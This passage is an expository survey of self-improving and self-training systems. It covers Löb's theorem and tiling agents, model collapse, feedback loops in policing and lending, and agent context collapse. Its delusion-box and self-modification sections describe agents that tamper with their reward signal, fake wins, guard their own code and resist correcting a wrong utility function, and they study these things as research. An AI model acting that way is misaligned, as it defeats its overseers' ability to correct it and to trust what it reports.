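4. T also proves that 0 is not equal to 1, and every statement follows from a contradiction.

Löb's theorem has a short proof that uses the sentence L, "If T proves L, then P," which refers to itself in much the same way as Thompson's program does.

1. If T proves L, it also proves that it has proved L. From these two facts and the meaning of L, it proves P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □L → □P.
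2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → P.
3. The statement □L → P is what L says, so T has now proved L.
4. T can therefore prove □L. Combining this with step 2, it proves P.

A theory can be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and still be unable to prove its own soundness. Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is sound, but their reasons come from outside that theory. An agent whose theory proved its own soundness would be dangerous, because the agent could prove any rewrite useful and would have no basis for rejecting one.

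### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined what the theorem means for an agent that builds its own successor. They did the work in connection with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building a very similar agent, which would approve building another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

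Suppose agent A acts only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building agent B, which has the same goal and follows the same rule but runs faster. A cannot list B's future actions without first doing all of B's reasoning. It knows only that whenever B acts, T proves P, the statement that the action will achieve the goal. To approve B, A must infer P from □P ("T proves P"), but Löb's theorem prevents T from justifying that step in general. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, a proof-based agent cannot, by this direct route, approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as itself.

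It can approve a weaker one. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that anything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle for T₁, and so on up to T₅. No theory in this sequence includes the principle for itself, so the collapse does not occur.

| Agent | Theory it reasons in | Strongest theory it can vouch for | Successors still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | T₅ | T₄ | 5 |
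| First successor | T₄ | T₃ | 4 |
| Second successor | T₃ | T₂ | 3 |
| Third successor | T₂ | T₁ | 2 |
| Fourth successor | T₁ | T₀ | 1 |
| Fifth successor | T₀ | None | 0 |

An agent that rewrote itself once a day would use up the five levels in five days, and a million levels would allow only a million rewrites. Combining all the numbered theories into one doesn't remove the limit. The combined theory can justify trusting T₅ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but the successor has to use a theory with a particular number, and that number falls with each later rewrite. Each successor can also prove fewer things than its parent, even if it has better hardware, which is a problem for a system that is supposed to improve.

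### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods could avoid the countdown, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. One method, parametric polymorphism, came from the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein. It adds a symbol, κ, to the theory to stand for an unspecified whole number. When the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1. For example, a parent might prove that its goal will survive the next κ handovers. After one handover, κ − 1 remain.

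Every generation can use the same theory, because the theory leaves the size of κ unspecified. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant suggested that a later agent would find that κ had run out. Another replied that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always approve a successor like itself. The method lets an agent trust its successors in this limited way, but the agent still cannot assert that everything its own theory proves is true.

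In 2015, Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, developed the wider problem under the name "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, who had observed that a writer cannot predict exactly what a character smarter than the writer would do. Similarly, an agent cannot predict exactly what a more capable successor would do, so it has to judge the successor by general features of its reasoning rather than by its individual actions. According to the LessWrong reference page *Tiling Agents*, doing this in a purely logical system would require all the agents to share the same axioms and the original agent to prove that whatever later agents conclude will be true, but the Löbian obstacle blocks that proof.

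In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and revises these probabilities over time. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays one dollar if it is true. The central requirement is, roughly, that no trading strategy that a computer can run in a reasonable time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

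This requirement gives the reasoner a kind of trust in its future self. Expecting its future probability to equal its present one on average is not enough. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.5 today and thinks next year's figure is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, which averages to 0.5. It could still believe that the statement is true only 10% of the time when next year's figure is 0.9, and 90% of the time when it is 0.1. It would then expect its future self to be consistently wrong.

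A reasoner that meets the market requirement, called a logical inductor, cannot keep making this mistake. If it kept undervaluing statements in the cases where it would later rate them highly, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying shares that pay off in those cases. In the long run, therefore, its present probability for a statement, conditional on its future probability being above some level, is at least about that level.

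The words "about" and "in the long run" are essential, as the statement X, "next year's probability for X will be below 0.5," shows. If next year's probability is 0.5 or more, X is false, so a reasoner cannot trust a future figure of exactly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same theory, explains that the guarantee lets the present reasoner access its future beliefs only with limited precision. The guarantee replaces a sharp cutoff with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above the chosen level. For statements like X, the probability settles so close to 0.5 that this weight stays near zero, and the guarantee requires nothing.

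The logical induction algorithm is also much too slow to use, and there is no general date by which a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs becomes reliable. That trust applies only to what the same program will believe later, so it doesn't provide a rule for deciding whether to replace that program with another.

### Whether practical systems need this

Taken literally, the Löbian obstacle affects only a hypothetical design, because practical AI systems do not act on proofs. A system that estimates probabilities or runs tests never has to claim that everything it concludes is true. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for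 agents that maximize expected utility.

Proof was attractive because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a serious fault that no later version corrects, the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of getting through a billion rewrites, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in 100 billion. Testing could hardly establish a risk that low, because 95% confidence would require roughly 300 billion independent trials without a failure.

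These figures assume that nobody repairs a fault after it enters. In the equation for error growth, a good outside check can bring g below 1, and the system can then tolerate occasional mistakes. A practical system therefore needs either extremely reliable approval of each change or a dependable way to correct bad changes afterward, and Löb's theorem rules out neither. Later researchers proposed statistical acceptance rules that limit the chance of approving a bad change.

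### The delusion box

Even a perfect proof that a rewrite will increase reward does not show that the reward reflects what the designer wanted. Ring and Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using an imaginary device called a delusion box. Every observation passes through the box on its way from the rest of the environment to the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a program that determines how the box alters them. The agent can therefore control what it sees without changing its own code.

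They considered four idealized agents with unlimited computing power:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Effect of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward contained in its observations | It sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal, judged by its observations | It produces observations that show the goal achieved |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | It produces an easily predicted sequence |
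| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | It avoids using the box consistently, because the box hides that information |

For the reinforcement learning agent, they derived a point by which it will start to use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it uses the box, its expected reward is at least P. If it doesn't, its expected reward is at most P × r + (1 − P), which allows for a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is about 91% sure.

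Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent this. It may be easy to prove that reprogramming the box will increase the rewards reaching the machine, and the target theorem requires only that increase. Eurisko's rule H59 had similarly raised its own score by altering the record that the scoring procedure read.

The problem becomes worse if the environment can also change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the reinforcement learning agent can only remain as it is or turn into a simple program that always receives a reward of zero. The agent still receives information about the outside world, even when the box falsifies its reward. Once the agent has set its reward to the maximum, only a change to its code can lower that reward. The optimal agent then acts exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

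They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to the real world. But many of their claims rest on informal arguments, and their result that this agent avoids the box concerns a version that already knows how its environment works. An agent that seeks only information would also be of limited use to someone who wants a particular job done.

### When an agent keeps its goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied agents that can replace their own utility function or policy, the rule by which they choose actions. They found that the outcome depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value, by typing a certain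 command instead of a move.

Suppose the original function gives the agent 0.6 per turn for playing well. After the replacement, the agent has no reason to play well, and its moves would earn only 0.1 per turn by the original function. Each later turn counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a constant 1 per turn is worth 10 in total. If the agent can issue the command without spoiling its current move, the three types of agent that Everitt and colleagues define calculate as follows:

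| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it assumes will choose later actions | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its function. The ignorant agent wrongly assumes that it will go on playing as before, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it will play badly after the change and judges that future by its current function. It gets 0.6 for the current turn and 0.9 for all later turns, so it keeps the original function.

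The theorem about realistic agents requires the initial policy to be optimal according to the realistic calculation. Neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about its environment may depend on its self-modifications, except through their effects on its actions. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and that nobody else modifies the agent. Under these conditions, the agent's current policy chooses an action at every step that is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a modified policy could still prescribe bad actions for other situations.

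Bill Hibbard had proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where an agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues removed that requirement, so their result holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. The agent may change its code, for instance to run faster, as long as the change doesn't reduce expected value under the original utility function.

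An agent that keeps its utility function can still deceive itself. The chess agent's original function is the reward it receives. A realistic agent would refuse to replace that function, but it might alter the chess program to report false victories. Everitt and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover this kind of self-deception.

The theorem also implies that an agent given the wrong utility function will usually resist correction, because correcting it would make the future worse by that function's standard. The same reasoning can lead a realistic agent to stop learning about its goals if learning would change its utility function, or to remove a rule that makes it explore if exploring lowers its expected utility.

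## Systems trained on data they helped produce, 2015–2026

The Gödel machine and the idealized agents that followed it decide whether to modify themselves, but most learning systems in commercial use do not. Engineers collect new data and train the model, adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. The weights determine how the model behaves, so training turns data into code. If the model influenced the data, its earlier outputs help shape its next version.

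### Loops that nobody designed

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned that systems which keep learning after release often end up influencing their own behavior. Their paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, was about the cost of maintaining such systems. A direct feedback loop arises when a model affects which data it will later learn from. For example, an online store's model learns only from clicks on the products it selected to show.

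A hidden feedback loop connects two systems through the outside world. One system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. A change to the reviews alters which products people click on, and the product system learns from those clicks. Trading models at two investment firms can affect each other in the same way, so a bug in one may change the prices the other learns from.

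Slow feedback loops are hard to notice, especially if engineers update a model only occasionally. Some begin when one system writes its predictions to a log and another team uses the log as input without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues suggested making some decisions at random, or preventing the model from influencing some of the data. If an online store showed randomly chosen products to 5% of its visitors, engineers could compare their clicks with those of visitors who saw the model's choices. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of algorithms that rely on predictions, notes that formal guarantees usually leave out feedback and retraining.

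### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a loop simple enough to analyze exactly. One police officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each past crime record, colored by district. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to that district and put the ball back.
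2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same color.

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in district A and 11% in district B. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to match each district's share of crime, which would give B 11/21, or 52.4%. But if B has a share x of the records, its expected share of new records is 11x / (11x + 10(1 − x)), which is larger than x unless one district has all the records.

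| B's share of records and patrols | B's expected share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

B's share therefore tends to rise whatever its current level, and in the limit B receives every patrol with probability 1. If the two crime rates are equal, the outcome depends on early chance. When each district starts with one record, B's final share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, so the system does not reliably settle near an even split even though the districts are alike.

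The theorem gives no timescale. With 50 records for each district at the start and one visit a day, the average drift would take more than 180 years to raise B's share to 60%. Over a shorter period, chance and the original records would matter more than the difference in crime rates. The drift is faster if that difference is larger or if the system gives less weight to old records.

The correction is to weight each record by the inverse of the probability of the visit that produced it. Suppose the officer has a 90% chance of going to B on each of 1,000 days:

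| District | Visits | Records | Weight of each record | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 100 |
| B | 900 | 99 | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 110 |

In the raw records, B appears to have ten times as much crime as A, while the weighted totals restore the true ratio of 11 to 10. Ensign and colleagues used an equivalent method that randomly discards 90% of B's records and 10% of A's, which leaves about 9.9 and 9. Both methods need a form of provenance, because the system has to know how likely each visit was. Neither works for a district that the officer never visits, and estimates for districts with few visits are noisy.

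"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" (2018) simulated patrols in two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the system learned only from crimes that officers discovered, that district's share climbed toward 100% within 1,000 simulated days. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the problem because those reports don't depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula for the long-run share gives the district about 60%. A filter that corrected the discovered records brought the share close to the true figure. The filter also worked on the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing program, though the predictions remained noisy.

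All these results assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. If officers search harder in one district, each visit there produces more records, and weighting by the probability of the visit does not correct for that.

### When retraining settles

The patrol model's predictions affect which crimes enter the records. Other predictions change the events themselves, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls these performative. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

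Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Each retraining finds the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous model. A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most that D(θ) can move per unit of change in θ. The loss is the prediction error that training minimizes, γ is its least curvature around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope can change when the parameters or data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ, which plays the same role as g in the loop equation. Retraining settles if the data shift weakly enough in response to the model, compared with how firmly they determine the best fit.

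Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers default when the bank predicts 50%. Each point added to the forecast raises interest rates enough to add 0.2 points to actual defaults. The bank retrains its model and predicts 70%, but 74% default. It then predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. The forecast settles at 75%, where it matches the actual default rate, so an accuracy check would find no error, even though five of those 75 points come from the higher interest rates.

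A forecast of 83% would have a lower squared error than the stable forecast, although only 77% of the borrowers would then default. Overstating the risk causes more defaults, which moves the default rate further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the stable and lowest-error models are close together when ε is small.

If ε is at least γ/β, retraining sometimes fails to settle. A forecast of a traffic jam, for instance, may send every driver to another road, so the next forecast predicts no jam and brings them all back. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, for a broader class of problems, that retraining on earlier rounds as well as the latest one can help. Suppose each retraining overshoots the stable point, so that a distance of 1 becomes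 −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. Averaging the two latest data sets changes the sequence to 1, −1.2, 0.12, 0.65, −0.46, −0.11, and it continues to shrink. If the error instead grew by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction each time, averaging would slow the growth but not stop it.

The condition requires a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which large neural networks generally lack, so the condition gives no guarantee for language models.

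### Model collapse

A language model can affect its successor's training data more directly, by writing it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training set. The models lose rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

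The main cause is that every sample is finite. If one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, a sample of 500 documents has a 61% chance of omitting it. A model that exactly reproduced a sample that omitted the disease would never mention it, and neither would any successor trained only on that model's output. Models also introduce errors when they are too simple to represent the data or when training finds an imperfect fit.

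The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a bell curve. Each generation draws 100 numbers from the current curve and replaces it with a new one fitted to them by maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, which lies closer to them than the true average does, so it underestimates the variance by 1% on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. With 10,000 numbers per generation, it would still be 99%.

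Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance no longer falls. Shumailov and colleagues nevertheless prove that with this unbiased estimate the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Both statements are true because a few runs with very high variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. The median run shows the difference:

| Generations | Maximum likelihood, average | Maximum likelihood, median | Unbiased, average | Unbiased, median |
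|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 100% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

The theory assumes that each generation uses only data from the latest model. (The article first printed the wrong condition for this, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) put right in an *Author Correction*.)

For the language test, they used a collection of Wikipedia text and OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue every 64-token passage of the original text (a token is a word or part of one) and trained the next generation of the model on those continuations.

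Later models trained without any of the original data lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the fifth-generation model wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

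The experiment used one small model and ran for only a few generations. The researchers adapted an already trained model each time instead of training one from scratch, and they still used real passages as prompts. They generated text with beam search, which favors likely continuations and so probably reduced variety further.

### Keeping the real data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues questioned the assumption that new data replaces old. The web keeps much of its older text, so they compared replacement with accumulation, in which each new model trains on the original data and everything earlier models produced.

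They proved a limit on the error for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation adds T examples, and random noise with variance σ² affects each answer. The error of the nth model, measured against the true relationship, is:

- with replacement, σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n
- with accumulation, σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By generation i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. If each generation instead trains on an ever larger set written entirely by its predecessor, the error still grows without limit, though more slowly than under replacement. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's, with approximate values in the last column.

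| Generations | Replacement | Accumulation | Growing, all-synthetic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 5.2 |
| No end | No limit | 1.64 | No limit |

The proof assumes a linear relationship, independent noise of constant size, unrelated inputs with equal variance, and at least d + 2 examples per generation. It also reuses the original inputs each time, so only the answers are synthetic. A language model writes both the questions and the answers, so its subject matter can drift, which the proof does not allow for. Even under the proof's assumptions, later models' error stays within 64% of the first model's but never improves on it, although the first model was trained on real data alone.

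Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The models got worse with each generation when their output replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it was added to that data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether models drift from their starting data rather than from human writing. A model that generates molecular structures also performed about equally well over eight rounds when data accumulated.

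Their image models did less well. With accumulation, the error on pictures of faces still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. Shumailov and colleagues count the loss of rare features as early collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit. This difference in definition explains some of the disagreement about whether accumulation "avoids" collapse.

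### Filtering with a verifier

Another remedy is to check synthetic data before training on it. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites two works on this approach. According to their titles, scaling up with synthetic data "requires verification", and verification brings "near-term improvements and long-term convergence".

A simple calculation shows how both could happen. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 35% contain ordinary errors, and 5% contain errors that a verifier cannot recognize. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers, 20% of those with ordinary errors, and all of those with errors it cannot recognize. Each new model reproduces the mix of answers that the verifier accepted, with no fresh data.

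| Rounds | Correct | Ordinary errors | Unrecognized errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 1 | 82% | 11% | 8% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 81% | Almost none | 19% |
| 20 | 59% | Almost none | 41% |

The first few rounds greatly improve the model. After that, its answers converge on the kinds the verifier tends to accept, and by round 20 the model is no better than at the start. Using the verifier to measure progress would hide this decline, because the share of accepted answers would rise every round. A test that checks the answers differently could reveal the decline, and fresh real data could slow it.

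Some developers instead limit what a model may write. *RePro* (2025) reports that, to prevent collapse, ProX and RefineX let a model clean up web pages only through a fixed set of operations, such as deletion. This keeps the model from adding its own claims but rules out the more extensive rewriting that other developers use.

### What current training practice shows

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of synthetic data in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study at Meta. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. An existing model produced the synthetic data by either rewriting real web pages or composing new textbook chapters from material such as keywords found on the web.

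| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web text | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

Training usually worked best when about 30% of the data was rewritten text. Using a stronger model to write the data did not reliably help. Text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion, and was sometimes worse.

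The rewritten pages may have worked better because they retain information from real pages, while textbook chapters generated from keywords depend mostly on information already in the generating model. The study did not isolate the cause.

Kang and colleagues' results contradict the strongest claims about collapse. They cite earlier work that found harm when as little as 1% of the training data was synthetic, in a test with a 124-million-parameter model. They projected that models trained on nearly every data set containing synthetic text would eventually reach a lower loss than models trained on web text alone. But they used unfiltered web text for comparison and judged the models mainly by loss. They also ran only one round of training on synthetic data, so their study cannot show whether errors accumulate from one generation to the next.

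The dispute has therefore narrowed but not ended. Replacing real data with model output made models worse in both Shumailov's and Gerstgrasser's experiments, and keeping some or all of the real data greatly reduced the damage. *Context Collapse* (2026) accepts that careful accumulation can prevent the worst outcomes but argues that even small amounts of synthetic data may limit what developers gain from larger models and data sets. Other researchers are using more synthetic data, and *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe that uses only synthetic data. None of the experiments described above follows large models through many generations.

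Accumulation also depends on knowing which data is real. That is easy for text collected before language models were common, but newer text needs a record of its origin or a reliable detector. *SynthSentry* describes its results as mixed and "at a scale that settles nothing on its own".

### A loop in a commercial model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a feedback loop in ChatGPT's training. After the company released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

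In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI checked, the reward used to train the Nerdy personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit of using these words also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewarded the habit, the model used the words more often, and some of its answers became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that contained the words.

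This loop differs from model collapse because the habit grew from a faulty score rather than the loss of rare cases. Keeping real data would not have corrected the score. OpenAI's evidence does not show how much of the growth came from reused answers and how much from the reward's direct effect on the model.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the habit when they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company added an instruction to Codex to avoid the words, which changed the model's input but not its weights.

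## Models and agents that build on their own text, 2020–2026

ChatGPT's goblin habit spread from one version to the next through training. A language model can also build on its own output within a single answer, while its weights stay the same. The model writes one token at a time. The software running it adds each token to the context, and the model reads the whole context again before choosing the next one. An early mistake can therefore affect everything that follows, even without an attacker or retraining.

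The loop is longer when a model keeps notes on past work and reads them before a new task. The notes start as data about what happened but work as code once the model follows them.

### Repetition and snowballing errors

In the shortest loops, a model keeps repeating the same phrase. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) found that each repetition of a phrase made the 2019 model GPT-2 more likely to repeat it again. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found the same effect for whole sentences, and it was stronger for sentences to which the model initially gave a higher probability.

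Suppose a model has a 10% chance of repeating a sentence it has just written, and each repetition doubles the odds of another. The chance rises with each repetition, to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. If the software always takes the most likely continuation, a model that reaches 64% will repeat the sentence until something stops it. Drawing at random from the model's probabilities usually avoids this, because the model has a 90% chance of moving on at the first step.

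Language models can also build on their own factual errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually answered at once and then supported wrong answers with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its errors and GPT-4 87%. Their earlier answers had led both models to make claims that they could often recognise as false.

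These figures are for models that are now several generations old. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they no longer have to commit to an answer in the first word. But those steps are also the model's own text, and a mistake in one can still carry over to the next.

### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company DeepMind, gives a theory of how such errors arise. A model that learns to imitate experts by predicting their actions can go wrong even when its predictions are perfect, because the experts knew something that the model does not.

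Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The imitator has seen many experts do this, but nobody tells it where the prize is this time. It predicts that an expert would choose each box with probability ½, so it picks one at random. Say it picks box 1.

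If the imitator treats this choice as evidence, it applies Bayes' rule as it would to an expert's choice. An expert picks box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it is not:

P(prize in 1 | chose 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The imitator is now certain that it has found the prize, and it would have been equally certain about box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

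The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an action that the imitator set without knowing where the prize was. The notation for this is "do". The imitator would have picked box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize was:

P(prize in 1 | do(chose 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The imitator can learn about the prize by opening the box, because the contents come from outside, but not from its own choice. In general, a system can learn from the effects of its own actions but not from the fact that it took them.

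A second example in the paper shows that outside feedback does not always correct the delusion. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that treats its own play as evidence multiplies by 6 (0.6 / 0.1) the odds that its chosen machine is the best. If the machine then fails to pay, the imitator should divide the odds by 3 (0.75 / 0.25), so they still double after a loss. The table tracks an imitator that plays one machine and keeps losing.

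| Losses in a row | Belief that this machine is best, own plays as evidence | Own plays as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

The imitator on the left grows more confident with every loss. In one of the paper's three simulated runs of this kind of imitator, it played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. In another run it also favored a wrong machine, and in the third it happened to find the best one. In all three runs where the imitator treated its plays as interventions, it had moved to the best machine by the end. Six runs only illustrate the pattern, which follows from the arithmetic.

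For a language model, the hidden information is whatever the writers of its training text knew or intended. Someone who writes that a number is not prime has usually checked. If a model guesses the same sentence and then treats it as if an informed person had written it, the model will predict that a factorization follows. This is consistent with the snowballing errors, although Ortega and colleagues wrote before that study and did not measure language models.

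The delusion disappears if the context already reveals the hidden fact, because an imitator that can see the prize gains no false information from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues describe a training method that removes the problem: the model acts, and an expert then shows the right action for the situation the model has reached. Recorded demonstrations do not show what the expert would have done after a different choice, so they cannot provide this correction. In 2021 they considered training from recordings alone an open problem, and most of a language model's initial training data consists of such recordings.

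### Context collapse

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act and see the results. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes how the system repeatedly assembles, modifies and compresses an agent's context as the agent works. If the model does the compressing, its summary replaces the original record, and later steps can use only the summary.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a sudden failure of this kind on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications such as email and a file system. The agent kept notes using a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrote all its notes at every step.

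| Stage | Length of notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0 tokens | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

One rewrite removed more than 99% of an agent's notes and left the agent worse off than if it had never kept any. The researchers call this context collapse. They report a single case, which does not show how often it happens, but each full rewrite puts the entire memory at risk. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of destroying the notes, they would have about a 55% chance of surviving 60 rewrites.

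The paper also describes a slower loss, brevity bias, in which repeated attempts to improve a prompt produce short, general instructions. In an earlier study of software testing, a model repeatedly gave near-identical advice to create tests that check whether methods behave as expected. This advice is correct but leaves out the details that would have helped.

Their remedy, ACE, divides the notes into small items, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the model marked it helpful or harmful. In three separate roles, the same language model attempts the task, draws lessons from the attempt, and turns those lessons into new items. Ordinary software then merges the items into the notes and removes near-duplicates. The model can propose changes but cannot replace the whole collection with a summary. Some developers impose a similar restriction when a model cleans up training data,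 allowing it to use only fixed operations.

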